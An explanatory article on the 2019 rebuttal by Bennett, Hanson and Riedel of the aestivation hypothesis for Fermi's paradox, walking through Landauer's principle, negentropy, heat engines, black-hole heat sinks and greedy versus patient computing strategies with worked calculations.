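# Bennett, Hanson and Riedel's rebuttal of the aestivation hypothesis

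## The proposal that civilizations wait for a colder universe

The Fermi paradox is that technological civilizations seem likely to exist elsewhere, given billions of stars and billions of years, yet no one has found any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed as an answer to Fermi's paradox that advanced civilizations spread early, took control of large regions of space, and are now dormant until the universe is colder. The proposal is called the aestivation hypothesis, after the biological term for dormancy through a hot season. Sandberg and colleagues argued on thermodynamic grounds that a unit of energy could support up to 10^30 times more computation in the far future than it could today. Bennett, Hanson and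 Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that this reasoning misapplies the physics of computation, and that a civilization can use its stored resources now without losing anything later.

### The two papers and their authors

Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković wrote the proposal. All three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at the University of Oxford that closed in 2024, and Ćirković also worked at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. The paper's title quotes a line from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft.

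Sources give different publication dates for *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. Oxford's repository record lists it in volume 69, issue 11 of the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, dated November 1, 2016. But according to *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson's blog post announcing the comment, the preprint came out in April 2017 and the journal version a few months later. Presumably the journal was running behind its nominal schedule. The comment was released as a preprint on February 19, 2019, and published the same year in *Foundations of Physics*, volume 49, pages 820–829.

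Charles H. Bennett has the longest history with the subject of the comment's three authors. According to IBM (2026), he was recruited to the company's research laboratory by Rolf Landauer, the physicist whose principle is at the center of this dispute. In 1973 Bennett showed there that computation need not dissipate energy in the way many had assumed. In March 2026 the Association for Computing Machinery named Bennett and Gilles Brassard the recipients of the 2025 Turing Award for founding work in quantum information.

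Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University with a master's degree in physics. According to his page *Robin D. Hanson*, he has published on reversible computation and interstellar colonization, and he coined the phrase "The Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a visible civilization. He was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. C. Jess Riedel is a physicist who studies decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings destroys quantum superpositions. According to his page *C. Jess Riedel*, he worked at IBM from 2012 to 2014 and at the Perimeter Institute in Canada from 2014 to 2019, and is now at NTT Research.

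### Entropy, negentropy and free energy

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what an observer knows about it. If there are Ω equally likely arrangements, the entropy is S = k ln Ω, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two arrangements and so carries k ln 2 of entropy, while a bit of known value carries none. Dividing any physical entropy by k ln 2 expresses it in bits. The total entropy of an isolated system never falls, by the second law of thermodynamics, so a civilization can move entropy elsewhere but cannot get rid of it.

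A system with a given energy U has a maximum possible entropy, S_max(U), and physicists say it has thermalized when it reaches that maximum. Its negentropy is the difference between this maximum and its current entropy, S_max(U) − S. If a closed box of gas is hot at one end and cold at the other, an engine placed between the two ends can lift a weight. Once the gas mixes to a single temperature, the box still contains the same amount of energy, but no engine inside it can use that energy to do work. The box has lost its free energy, the part of its energy that can become work. Most of the stored energy of interest in a charged battery is free energy.

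Bennett and colleagues also define two terms that other writers use loosely. A *reservoir* is a bounded system that the civilization can manipulate, such as a battery or a tank of gas. A *bath* is an effectively infinite, thermalized system whose temperature the civilization does not set. The relevant bath is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills all of space and is left over from the hot early universe.

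### Why computers must erase bits

Landauer noticed in 1961 that ordinary computers routinely erase information about their earlier states. The instruction "set this bit to 0", for example, leaves the bit at 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of physics keep distinct states of a closed system distinct, so the information erased from the computer's memory must end up in the surroundings as entropy.

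Bennett points out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that erasing a random bit creates no net entropy. The bit loses k ln 2 of entropy, the surroundings gain k ln 2, and the transfer can in principle be reversed. Erasing a bit whose value was already fixed by the computation is wasteful, because the surroundings gain entropy while the entropy of the memory stays the same.

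Reversible computing avoids the waste because no step merges two states. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps until its memory is back in its initial state. If the machine also runs slowly enough, the dissipation per step can be as small as one likes, and the only remaining dissipation comes from setting up the input and writing down the output.

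The temperature of the sky matters to a computing civilization mainly because hardware makes errors. With perfect hardware, the civilization could calculate almost indefinitely on very little energy. Sandberg and colleagues model a stored bit as an object held behind an energy barrier of height E_b. Heat can push the object over the barrier with a probability proportional to e^(−E_b/kT), and the object can also pass through the barrier by quantum tunneling, at a rate that does not depend on temperature. Heavier bits, higher barriers and colder surroundings all make errors rarer, but never impossible.

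Each random flip adds entropy to the machine. An error-correcting code restores the data by moving that randomness onto spare bits, which the machine must reset before reusing. Better circuit design does not remove the need for these resets. *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* considers a reversible circuit that receives all its inputs at the start and in which every wire flips with some fixed probability at each time step. To compute a function reliably, such a circuit must grow exponentially in size with the number of steps. Supplying fresh, known bits throughout the computation avoids this growth, but in a finite memory those bits come from erasing old ones.

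The amount of erasure required does at least depend on the number of errors rather than the total number of steps. *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic* observes that if n bits contain H bits of entropy each, a machine can use reversible operations to concentrate the entropy into n × H of them, then replace only those. The paper also finds that the entropy savings of reversible computing are highly sensitive to the error rate. Both sides of the dispute accept that even an ideal civilization has to erase some bits, and that its limiting resource is therefore the means of erasing them.

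### Landauer's principle from a tape, a work store and a bath

The proposal is a verbal argument without a specified model. Bennett and colleagues built a four-part model of the clearest case in which the proposal's conclusion would hold.

The first part of the model is a memory tape of N bits, all initially zero. As the civilization computes, it swaps its random errors onto the tape until the tape is full and needs erasing. The second is a reservoir, such as a raised weight or an ideal battery, that can deliver a large but finite amount of work but cannot absorb appreciable entropy. The third is a bath that represents the cooling microwave background. Its temperature T(t) follows a schedule the civilization cannot influence. The last is a bit-erasing machine, which uses work to pump entropy from the tape into the bath and also has too few internal states to hold appreciable entropy itself.

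Landauer's principle then follows in three steps. A tape of N random bits contains the entropy

ΔS = N k ln 2,

and blanking the tape means removing all of it. The work store cannot take it and neither can the machine, so by the second law the bath's entropy must rise by at least this amount. The bath is already at maximum entropy for its energy, and the only way to raise its entropy is to add heat. Temperature is by definition the exchange rate between the two:

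ΔQ = T ΔS = N k T ln 2.

Energy is conserved, and the tape's energy is the same whether its bits are random or zero. All of that heat must therefore have started out as work from the reservoir:

W = N k T ln 2.

This is the least work that will do the job; a clumsier machine needs more. (Bennett and colleagues measure temperature in units of energy, so k does not appear in their version.)

One of the two erasing machines they suggest is a Szilard engine, a box containing a single gas particle, with a removable partition in the middle. The particle's position, left or right, represents one bit. To erase a bit from the tape, the machine swaps it with the particle's position, so that the tape has a known value and the particle is on an unknown side. It then removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston in until the particle is confined to the left half. A one-particle gas in volume V exerts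 a pressure kT/V, so halving the volume at constant temperature takes work kT ln 2, all of which leaves through the walls as heat. With a colder bath, the particle exerts less pressure, so the compression takes less work.

A work store with energy E can thus pay for

N = E / (k T ln 2)

erasures. E is fixed and T falls with time, so the civilization gets more erasures by waiting. Within this model Sandberg and colleagues are simply right. Bennett and colleagues go on to dispute whether real resources resemble the model's work store, since treating them that way conflates energy with free energy.

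### What one joule buys

Zibin, Moss and Scott (2007), in *The Evolution of the Cosmic Microwave Background*, calculated how the cosmic microwave background will cool. Its temperature is now 2.725 K and falls in inverse proportion to the expansion of space, at present by only about a millionth of a kelvin every 5,000 years. But the expansion is accelerating toward steady exponential growth, called de Sitter expansion, in which the temperature also falls exponentially.

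It does not fall forever. An object in an otherwise empty de Sitter universe sees faint thermal radiation at a temperature of

T_dS = ħH / 2πk,

where H is the expansion rate and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Sandberg and colleagues put this at 2.67 × 10^-30 K. Once the microwave background has cooled below that floor, the de Sitter radiation drowns it out and further waiting brings no colder bath. The time needed is roughly (1/H) ln(T_0/T_dS), with T_0 the temperature today. (The preprint of the proposal has H in that formula where 1/H belongs.) With 1/H at about 14 billion years and the logarithm at about 69, the answer comes to some 10^12 years. Zibin and colleagues give one trillion years, the proposal 1.4 trillion.

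The temperature floor helps the proposal, because if the sky kept cooling without limit, waiting a little longer would always be better and no civilization would ever have reason to wake up.

Putting the temperatures into N = E/(kT ln 2) with E equal to one joule gives the following.

| When | Bath temperature | Erasures per joule | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.725 K | 3.8 × 10^22 | 1 |
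| In about 270 billion years | 10^-8 K | 1.0 × 10^31 | 2.7 × 10^8 |
| In about 10^12 years | 2.7 × 10^-30 K | about 4 × 10^52 | about 10^30 |

The middle row is a milestone in the proposal because tunneling replaces heat as the main source of errors at around 10^-8 K. Below that temperature, colder surroundings still reduce the energy each erasure needs, but they no longer make errors much rarer.

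The last row is the basis for the proposal's most striking comparison. Sandberg and colleagues write that the mass-energy of the Earth alone, used late, would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. The arithmetic is correct within the model. They take the mass of the Earth as 5.9 × 10^24 kg and that of the observable universe as 6 × 10^52 kg, which is about 10^28 times larger. A gain of 10^30 exceeds this ratio. The Earth's mass-energy could power about 2 × 10^94 erasures at the de Sitter temperature, compared with about 2 × 10^92 for the whole universe at the present temperature.

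In the proposal, a working civilization would not get the full factor, because computing gives off heat that warms the computer above the temperature of the sky around it. A civilization spread over a sphere 50 megaparsecs in radius, the size of a supercluster of galaxies, would sit at about 2.8 × 10^-11 K if it used a single watt. Its temperature rises as the fourth root of its power, so a fixed amount of energy allows more erasures the more slowly the civilization uses it. In the extreme case, near 10^-30 K, the mass of a supercluster would allow 10^115 erasures, with a pause of 100 quadrillion years at each one.

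Sandberg and colleagues consider a system at 10^-8 K more realistic. It would run on about the power of a large power plant today for 5.7 × 10^44 years, provided its matter lasted that long, and achieve 10^93 erasures. The same fuel used at today's background temperature would give roughly 7 × 10^84. In this more realistic case, waiting would therefore multiply the number of erasures by a few hundred million, which is still an enormous gain but far less than 10^30.

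### From thermodynamics to missing aliens

To turn this into an answer to Fermi's question, the proposal makes six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. Such civilizations can expand over large volumes and control what is in them.
3. They have solved their internal coordination problems.
4. A civilization can hold its territory against others.
5. Some non-zero share of mature civilizations aestivate.
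6. Aestivation is largely invisible from outside.

Sandberg and colleagues regard the first two as likely, and note that if either is false, the paradox has a different answer. They find the third and fourth hard to judge. The sixth lets astronomers test the hypothesis, because sleeping civilizations that want to preserve their future fuel should be suppressing processes that permanently lose matter, such as gas escaping into intergalactic space.

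The thermodynamic argument supports the fifth assumption, that some civilizations lie dormant. Read literally, this assumption is weak, since a single dormant civilization would satisfy it, but Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković need it to explain why nobody sees the civilizations that stay active. They argue that almost any goal, whether happiness, knowledge or something humans would not recognize, benefits from more information processing. A strategy that multiplies the amount of processing by an astronomical factor should therefore appeal to civilizations with very different values. The prospect of this gain also gives dormant civilizations a motive to police the others. Because even one visible civilization could undermine the explanation, they propose that dormant civilizations would leave automatic systems running to stop newcomers from using up the fuel.

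The gain from waiting grows as e^(Ht), where H is only about 7 × 10^-11 per year. A civilization that discounted the future by calendar time at any steady rate above H, even one part in ten billion per year, would do better to use all its resources at once. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mature civilization faces few of the dangers that make discounting sensible, and that what matters is the time it experiences. A trillion years would pass in an instant for a civilization that switched itself off. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on a large gain at the end of the wait, and without one the fifth assumption loses its main support.

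Because the proposal is informal, Bennett and colleagues restate the argument before rebutting it. In their summary, the basic resource for computation is negentropy. For practical purposes it can be measured in energy, because ordered stores of other conserved quantities, such as aligned spins, seem to make up only a small fraction of the negentropy in nature. Reversible computing uses little negentropy, but some physical errors remain, and correcting them eventually requires erasing bits and ejecting the entropy into an external system. The energy this takes, given by Landauer's principle, is lowest at the temperature of the coldest natural bath, which in the future will be the cosmic background. A civilization may therefore gather energy early, but it can do far more computation by storing that energy until the background has cooled. Sandberg confirmed by email that this was a fair summary.

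## Why matter out of equilibrium can be used now without loss

Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting benefits a civilization whose only resource is a store of pure work, but their main criticism is that real resources are different.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel argue that the mistake comes from confusing energy with free energy. Sandberg and colleagues count erasures by dividing a reservoir's total energy by kT ln 2, which assumes that all of the energy can be extracted as work. Such a reservoir would have essentially no entropy and no capacity to absorb any. But most matter in the universe is out of equilibrium with other matter, and it can absorb entropy without the cosmic background. Sandberg and colleagues do not state outright that entropy can go only to the background. Bennett and colleagues infer this assumption from the erasure count.

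### One bit of negentropy for one bit of error

For example, suppose a civilization has a spare memory tape of N blank bits. It can swap them with N random bits in its computer. The swap is reversible, needs no energy if all the bit values have the same energy, and works equally well at 3 K and at 3,000 K. It reduces the tape's negentropy from N bits to zero.

Sandberg and colleagues concede a version of this, noting that a civilization could use an ordered store of spins, or of some other conserved quantity, instead of energy to erase information. They set the idea aside because building such a store would presumably take work, unless the civilization found an untapped one. Bennett and colleagues reply in effect that untapped stores are everywhere, since two bodies at different temperatures are also an ordered system.

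Their general statement covers any reservoir with energy U and entropy S. Its maximum entropy S_max(U) depends on physical properties such as the kinds of particles in it, their conserved charges, and the largest volume it can fill without falling apart. As long as S is below S_max, there is generally a reversible process that moves entropy from the memory into the reservoir. The memory has the same energy whether its bits are random or blank, so the reservoir's energy does not change either. The process can continue until the reservoir has thermalized, which allows at most

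N = (S_max(U) − S) / (k ln 2)

erasures. This is the reservoir's negentropy in bits. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, and so the limit is the same today as in a trillion years.

The word "generally" is needed because, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, one can construct reservoirs that have plenty of room for entropy but no reversible process that fills it. Such cases involve constraints beyond the first and second laws of thermodynamics. The argument for aestivation relies only on those two laws, so the exception doesn't support it. But the exception does mean that the formula gives a maximum, which a particular lump of matter might not reach.

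The one-for-one rate is compatible with Landauer's principle. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), a paper on searches for galaxy-spanning civilizations, also states the principle without mentioning temperature, as one unit of entropy produced per erasure. This is the relevant form if negentropy is the scarce resource.

### Two bodies and a heat engine

To show how ordinary matter can replace the blank tape, Bennett and colleagues consider a reservoir with a hot part at temperature T_1 and a cold part at T_2. A Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that creates no entropy, runs between them and powers the bit eraser.

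1. The hot part gives up a small amount of heat Q, and with it an amount of entropy Q/T_1.
2. The engine turns part of that heat into work, W = Q(1 − T_2/T_1), and passes the remainder to the cold part. The remainder carries all of the entropy that left the hot part.
3. The eraser spends W on pumping entropy from the tape into the cold part. At T_2, each bit takes kT_2 ln 2 of work, so W pays for W/(kT_2 ln 2) bits.
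4. The work arrives in the cold part as heat. The cold part has now gained exactly the Q that the hot part lost.

The two parts have the same total energy as before, and their total entropy has risen by exactly the amount that left the tape. Step 3 is Landauer's principle in its usual form, with the cold part of the reservoir replacing the cosmic background. The civilization can repeat the cycle until the two parts reach the same temperature.

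Neither paper puts numbers to this, but a small example is easy to work out. Take two bodies that each have a heat capacity of 1 joule per kelvin, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K. The first joule to leave the hot body yields about 0.75 J of work and pays for some 7.8 × 10^20 erasures. The yield drops as the temperatures converge, and by the time the bodies are at 260 K and 240 K a joule pays for only about 3.3 × 10^19. Since the total energy stays constant, both bodies end at 250 K. Their combined entropy has gone up by

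ln(250/400) + ln(250/100) = 0.446 J/K,

and dividing by k ln 2 gives about 4.7 × 10^22 erasures.

Pressing the two bodies together would also have brought them to 250 K, with the same energy and the same entropy, so the civilization lost nothing by performing the erasures instead. It used up the temperature difference, which direct contact would have destroyed anyway.

The same example shows the difference between energy and free energy. If the heat capacities stay constant down to absolute zero, the bodies contain 500 J of heat. An engine with no eraser attached brings both bodies to 200 K and extracts 100 J of work. The other 400 J stays in the bodies, but they cannot turn it into work by themselves. Using the 100 J to erase bits into the bodies warms them from 200 K to 250 K and gives the same 4.7 × 10^22 erasures as before.

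### Whether early erasures use up later ones

An obvious objection to this example is that erasing bits into matter at 250 K seems very wasteful. With the same 100 J of work, the civilization could have made about 3.8 × 10^24 erasures by using today's sky, at 2.725 K, as its heat sink. That is some eighty times as many as in the example. With the sky of the far future, it could make about 4 × 10^54.

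A reader commenting under *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* objected that putting entropy into a warm body necessarily heats it, so a civilization that erases bits this way gains nothing over ordinary erasure at a high temperature and gives up the bonus for waiting. Erasing one bit at 250 K does take as much energy as erasing roughly 10^32 bits at the de Sitter temperature.

The energy is still in the reservoir, and the civilization can use it again once the sky is colder. A short calculation, which Bennett and colleagues do not give, shows how much the early erasures reduce the number possible later.

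Suppose that the civilization waits until the background has reached its final temperature T_f and then runs a reversible engine between the reservoir and the sky until the reservoir has also cooled to T_f. The reservoir starts with energy U and entropy S and finishes with U_f and S_f. The sky must take in the entropy the reservoir gives up, plus k ln 2 for each of the N bits erased along the way. It can only do so by absorbing T_f times that much heat, and the heat has to come from the reservoir:

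U − U_f = T_f (S − S_f + N k ln 2).

Solving for N gives

N = (U − T_f S + constant) / (k T_f ln 2),

where the constant, T_f S_f − U_f, depends only on the final state. The useful energy of the reservoir thus depends on the entropy it already holds and on the temperature of the sink. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, describes exergy, the engineer's term for extractable work, in the same way.

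Today, a civilization can move a random bit into the reservoir or send it to the sky. If it moves the bit into the reservoir, U stays the same and S rises by k ln 2, so N falls by exactly one. If it sends the bit to the sky, the reservoir keeps its entropy but loses kT_0 ln 2 of energy, where T_0 is the sky's present temperature. N then falls by T_0/T_f, or about 10^30.

The proposal's factor of 10^30 is real, but it is the loss from dumping entropy into the sky too early. Bennett and colleagues write that a civilization that does this "eats the seed corn". A civilization that keeps the entropy in matter it controls gives up one later erasure for each early one, so its total over all time is unchanged. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett 2026), a paper on the waste heat that cold computers would emit, cites the rebuttal for the same conclusion, that operations performed now need not require more resources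 than those deferred.

With the two bodies, the later total is about 2 × 10^55 erasures, and using the temperature difference today lowers it by 4.7 × 10^22. This loss is negligible, but it also means that the early erasures are a tiny share of what the same matter would eventually allow. The proposal's figure for the far future is close to correct, because nearly all of a reservoir's energy is free energy when the sink is that cold. The mistake is to infer that a civilization must stay idle to collect that energy.

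The reader under Hanson's post also argued that a truly reversible erasure would require the civilization not to act on the world. Another commenter, evidently one of the rebuttal's authors since they mentioned "our paper", replied that "reversible" has a technical meaning in thermodynamics. The civilization can act without having to undo anything, as long as it creates no net entropy and so leaves its resources no smaller than they would otherwise have been. A later commenter, apparently the same reader, accepted that the argument was about negentropy as the scarce resource.

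The other point, about leakage, has more substance. The calculation assumes that the reservoir keeps its heat for a trillion years, and each joule that escapes before then means about 4 × 10^52 fewer later erasures. Leakage would not count against early use in the two-body example, because two bodies at 250 K radiate less in total than one at 400 K and one at 100 K. Cold fuel is a harder case because it has little heat to lose while untouched, but erasing bits into it converts some of it into heat that the civilization must then retain. How much this matters depends on how good insulation can get, and Bennett and colleagues explicitly leave aside the question of its ultimate limits.

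Waiting has its own losses, because temperature differences in nature run down whether or not anyone uses them. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* reports that, apart from the formation of black holes, the largest source of entropy in the present universe is dust absorbing starlight and re-emitting it. A civilization that only sleeps loses that negentropy permanently. If early and late use give the same total, even a slight preference for earlier results favors starting now.

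### Cooling a computer without waiting for the sky

Low temperatures are also attractive because cold hardware makes fewer errors. Sandberg and colleagues grant that a civilization could refrigerate its computers, but they write that cooling itself dissipates energy because it requires work against a hot environment. They think the most efficient method is to connect the computer to the coldest natural heat bath.

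Bennett and colleagues reject both claims in an appendix. Cooling requires negentropy but does not have to destroy it. In their example, a charged battery drives a Carnot cycle in reverse, pumping heat from one body to another that starts at the same temperature. The resulting temperature difference can later recharge the battery. If the two bodies from the earlier example both start at 200 K, a battery that supplies 100 J can cool one to 100 K and heat the other to 400 K. Running the cycle forward then returns the full 100 J.

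Connecting a warm computer directly to a cold bath lets heat flow across a temperature difference, which creates entropy that an engine placed between them would have avoided.

Refrigeration does not get around Landauer's principle. Garrett gives the standard limit for an ideal refrigerator: removing heat Q from hardware at temperature T and rejecting it to surroundings at T_amb takes work of at least Q(T_amb − T)/T. Erasing a bit inside the cold hardware releases heat of kT ln 2, and pumping that heat out takes another k(T_amb − T) ln 2 of work. The sum is kT_amb ln 2, the same as without the refrigerator. A civilization that refrigerates its computer therefore does the same work per erasure but needs fewer erasures, because the hardware makes fewer mistakes. The main added work is removing heat that leaks in from outside. Each joule that leaks into hardware kept at a hundredth of the surrounding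 temperature takes at least 99 joules of work to remove.

Errors are also not the only thing that uses up negentropy. In the most physically realistic designs, driving a computation forward at a finite speed causes a kind of friction, and Bennett and colleagues point out that the proposal leaves this out. The friction per logical operation is inversely proportional to the time τ allowed for it. If errors occur at a steady rate, their cost per operation grows in proportion to τ. The total has the form

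a/τ + bτ,

which is smallest at τ = √(a/b). A civilization short of negentropy thus has a best speed at which to compute. That speed may be very slow, and a colder computer lowers b and makes it slower still. But as Hanson argues in his post, a civilization that wants to run slowly has all the more reason to begin as soon as it can.

### Black holes colder than the sky

The cosmic background is not even the coldest thing available today. Sandberg and colleagues say so themselves in a footnote, where they mention the horizons of supermassive black holes as an alternative place to send heat. A black hole of mass M has the temperature

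T = ħc³ / 8πGMk,

where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light, so heavier holes are colder. A hole with the mass of the Sun is at about 6 × 10^-8 K, and one of a billion solar masses is at about 6 × 10^-17 K.

At that temperature, an erasure takes about 6 × 10^-40 J, compared with 2.6 × 10^-23 J at the temperature of today's sky. One joule would therefore allow about 4 × 10^16 times as many erasures. Even a civilization whose only resource was a pure work store would benefit. The improvement is far less than 10^30, but it exceeds the factor of a few hundred million that Sandberg and colleagues consider realistic for the future, and in principle it is available now.

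The idea predates the proposal. In *the ultimate refrigerator* (1997), a mailing-list post, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested building an insulating shell around a black hole so everything inside would cool to the hole's temperature. A cheaper version would be an orbiting station with its radiators pointed at the hole and its other side insulated.

Hanson (1997), in *Re: the ultimate refrigerator*, replied that the process would be very slow because so little radiation flows at such low temperatures. Dai then gave a formula for the rate at which a complete shell could pass heat into a black hole. For a shell at 1 K around a black hole of one solar mass, the formula gives 6.2 watts.

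Dai's formula allows about one erasure every ten days for a black hole of a billion solar masses with a shell at twice its temperature. A warmer shell allows faster erasure but loses more of the advantage of the hole's low temperature. With the shell at 10^-8 K, the rate is about 6.5 × 10^17 erasures per second. The civilization in the proposal, which uses about as much power as a power plant, would perform about 10^41 per second at that temperature.

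Insulation is a worse problem. Thermal radiation grows as the fourth power of temperature, so a shell at 10^-8 K would have to block all but about one part in 5 × 10^33 of the radiation reaching it from the sky. It would also have to block radiation from nearby sources. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) lists accretion disks, coronas and jets among the energy sources around black holes, and any of these would overwhelm such a cold radiator.

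The equipment would also have to be enormous. Yurtsever (2019), in *Fundamental limits on information processing from black-hole thermodynamics*, notes that anything carrying a bit into a black hole must have a wavelength short enough to fit inside it. This sets a minimum energy for the carrier, and by his rough estimate each bit raises the hole's entropy by at least 2.4k, about three and a half times the Landauer minimum of k ln 2. The horizon of a billion-solar-mass hole is about 6 billion kilometers across, and a civilization would need to emit waves on roughly that scale to keep the entropy increase near its minimum.

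*Life under a black sun* (Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala, 2016), the source for the proposal's footnote, considers a more workable arrangement, in which an engine runs between the sky as the hot body and a black hole as the cold one. This is the two-part reservoir on an astronomical scale. The power is greatest when the radiator facing the hole is at about three quarters of the sky's temperature, or 2 K, which gives up nearly all of the hole's coldness to extract energy faster. A hole of one solar mass would then yield only about 250 watts. The hole at the center of the Milky Way, with about four million solar masses, would yield 4 × 10^15 watts, roughly 200 times the world's energy consumption at the time.

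This opportunity is also temporary. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the background will become colder than a billion-solar-mass black hole in about 520 billion years, if the hole's mass stays constant. From then on, the hole will lose heat to the sky.

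## When waiting does pay: matter at one temperature under a cooling sky

The temperature differences inside a civilization's matter eventually run out. Once the matter is all at one temperature, it can do no work by itself, and the civilization can exploit only the temperature difference between the matter and the sky. Bennett and colleagues agree with the aestivation hypothesis that waiting helps in this situation, and they calculate by how much.

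### Work from warm matter and a colder sky

Suppose the reservoir starts at temperature T_R and has a constant heat capacity C, the heat needed to warm it by one kelvin. A reversible heat engine runs between the reservoir and the cosmic background, which is at a lower temperature T. The reservoir's temperature T′ falls from T_R to T as the engine runs.

Each time the reservoir gives up a little heat dQ_R, the engine turns part of it into work dW and passes the rest, dQ_B, to the background. Energy conservation gives

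dQ_R = dQ_B + dW.

A reversible engine creates no entropy, so the entropy entering the background equals the entropy leaving the reservoir:

dQ_B/T = dQ_R/T′.

Together these give dW = dQ_R(1 − T/T′). Cooling the reservoir by dT′ releases heat C dT′, and adding up the work over the whole fall in temperature gives

W = C(T_R − T) − CT ln(T_R/T).

The first term is the heat that the reservoir gives up. The second is the part of that heat that must flow into the background to carry away the reservoir's entropy. Dividing W by kT ln 2, the work per erasure, and writing β for T_R/T gives

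N = (C / (k ln 2)) (β − 1 − ln β).

In a University of Rhode Island physics exercise, *Work extracted from finite heat reservoir in infinite environment*, the fraction of the reservoir's excess heat that such an engine can turn into work is 1 − ln β/(β − 1), where β is the reservoir's temperature divided by the sky's. This is about 95% for a reservoir a hundred times as hot as the sky, but about 0.5% for one only 1% hotter, so a small temperature difference yields almost no work.

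### Greedy and patient strategies

Bennett and colleagues compare two ways of using the reservoir. A greedy civilization exploits any temperature difference as soon as it appears. A patient one waits until the background reaches its final temperature T_f, then runs the engine once.

The greedy civilization begins with a large round of erasures, which cools its reservoir to the present temperature of the sky. It can do nothing more until the sky has cooled by some small amount ΔT. The reservoir then has about CΔT of heat to give, and the engine can turn only a fraction ΔT/2T of that into work. Multiplying the two gives CΔT²/2T of work, which pays for

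(C / (k ln 2)) × ½(ΔT/T)²

erasures. Halving the step doubles the number of rounds but cuts the yield of each round to a quarter, so the total from all the later rounds halves. As the steps shrink toward zero, so does that total. A civilization that follows the sky down continuously therefore gets nothing after its first round. Its heat still drains into the sky, but always across a difference too small for the engine to use.

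The comment gives no numerical example, but one can be built from a reservoir at 300 K and a sky that cools from 3 K to 0.03 K. In units of C/(k ln 2) erasures, the greedy civilization gets 100 − 1 − ln 100 = 94.4 from its first round and nothing afterwards. The patient civilization starts its engine with β = 10,000 and gets about 9,990, roughly 106 times as many. The two extract similar amounts of work, about 283 and 300 joules for each joule per kelvin of heat capacity. The patient civilization does better because an erasure at 0.03 K takes a hundredth of the work it takes at 3 K.

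A civilization that has taken its first round at 3 K can still gain by waiting. The table shows what it gets from the cooled reservoir if it divides the sky's remaining cooling into steps that each lower the temperature by the same factor.

| Further rounds between 3 K and 0.03 K | Extra erasures, in units of C/(k ln 2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 |

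Even with a single late round, this civilization ends up with only about 189 units, because its first round sent 99% of the reservoir's heat into a 3 K sky.

Sandberg and colleagues consider whether a civilization might as well start computing now, since the wait is so short compared with its expected lifespan. They answer that using energy early is exponentially inefficient, and that most of the value comes at the end of the cooling. For a thermalized reservoir under an open sky, the greedy calculation supports their answer.

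### Enclosing part of the sky

Bennett and colleagues see a way to act early even with thermalized matter. A civilization could build a large container with insulating walls, empty except for background radiation. This radiation has the same temperature as the sky, but it is a bounded system that the civilization controls. The warm matter and the cold radiation form a reservoir out of equilibrium, and an engine can run between them immediately. Because the civilization keeps the radiation, each early erasure again reduces the number of possible later erasures by only one.

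The container has to be very large because cold radiation holds so little heat. The energy density u of thermal radiation is proportional to T⁴, so its heat capacity per unit volume is 4u/T. Garrett gives an energy density of 0.26 electronvolts per cubic centimeter for today's background, so each cubic meter has a heat capacity of about 6.1 × 10^-14 joules per kelvin. To reach 1 joule per kelvin, about the heat capacity of a quarter of a gram of water, the civilization would need about 1.6 × 10^13 cubic meters of radiation, enough to fill a sphere 31 kilometers across.

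Suppose the civilization runs an engine between this sphere and a body at 300 K that also has a heat capacity of 1 joule per kelvin. The radiation's heat capacity rises steeply as it warms, so the two reach the same temperature at about 12 K, and the civilization gets about 28 units of erasures. A sphere ten times as wide would give about 99 units, close to the 104 available from the open sky at its present temperature. The civilization would keep all of the body's heat in the container, but using the open sky would lose 99% of it, along with 99% of what the body could have yielded in the far future.

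Bennett and colleagues assume that the walls need only a small amount of inert matter, which seems optimistic for small reservoirs. In a footnote on enclosing a whole galaxy to keep in its gas, Sandberg and colleagues consider a graphene balloon with a mass of 0.77 × 10^-6 kilograms per square meter. At that density, the wall of the 31-kilometer sphere would weigh about 2.4 metric tons for a quarter of a gram of water, and a wall that insulated well would presumably be much heavier. Larger containers do better because their volume grows faster than their surface, but the graphene would outweigh the water until there was enough water to form a ball nearly 80 kilometers across. This difficulty is practical and doesn't undermine the principle, since the civilization does not use up the walls.

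### The two conditions for waiting

A civilization can repeat the container scheme for as long as it can find more matter. Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that it has no reason to delay irreversible operations until two conditions hold:

1. It controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent any process that creates entropy, whether within the matter or between the matter and the background.
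2. That matter has thermalized internally, perhaps after eons of computation.

The present universe is far from meeting either condition. Stars are radiating heat into a cold sky, and a civilization that owned them without stopping this would fail the first condition. The second condition describes a heat death in every respect except gravity, which Bennett and colleagues compare to the early universe before structure formed. Once both conditions hold, any further entropy has to go into the sky that the civilization does not control, and waiting is the best strategy.

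Whether a civilization meets both conditions depends on what matter it can reach. One confined by neighbors, or by the expansion of space, could meet them while most of the universe was still out of equilibrium. But it would have to exhaust its own territory first, so it has no reason under these conditions to be dormant from the start.

The cooling sky also makes otherwise useless matter valuable. A rock at the present background temperature can't power anything today, but if a civilization keeps it from cooling, it will be 10^30 times hotter than the sky once the background reaches the de Sitter temperature. Bennett and colleagues point out that this gives civilizations another reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including the parts that are thermalized and inert.

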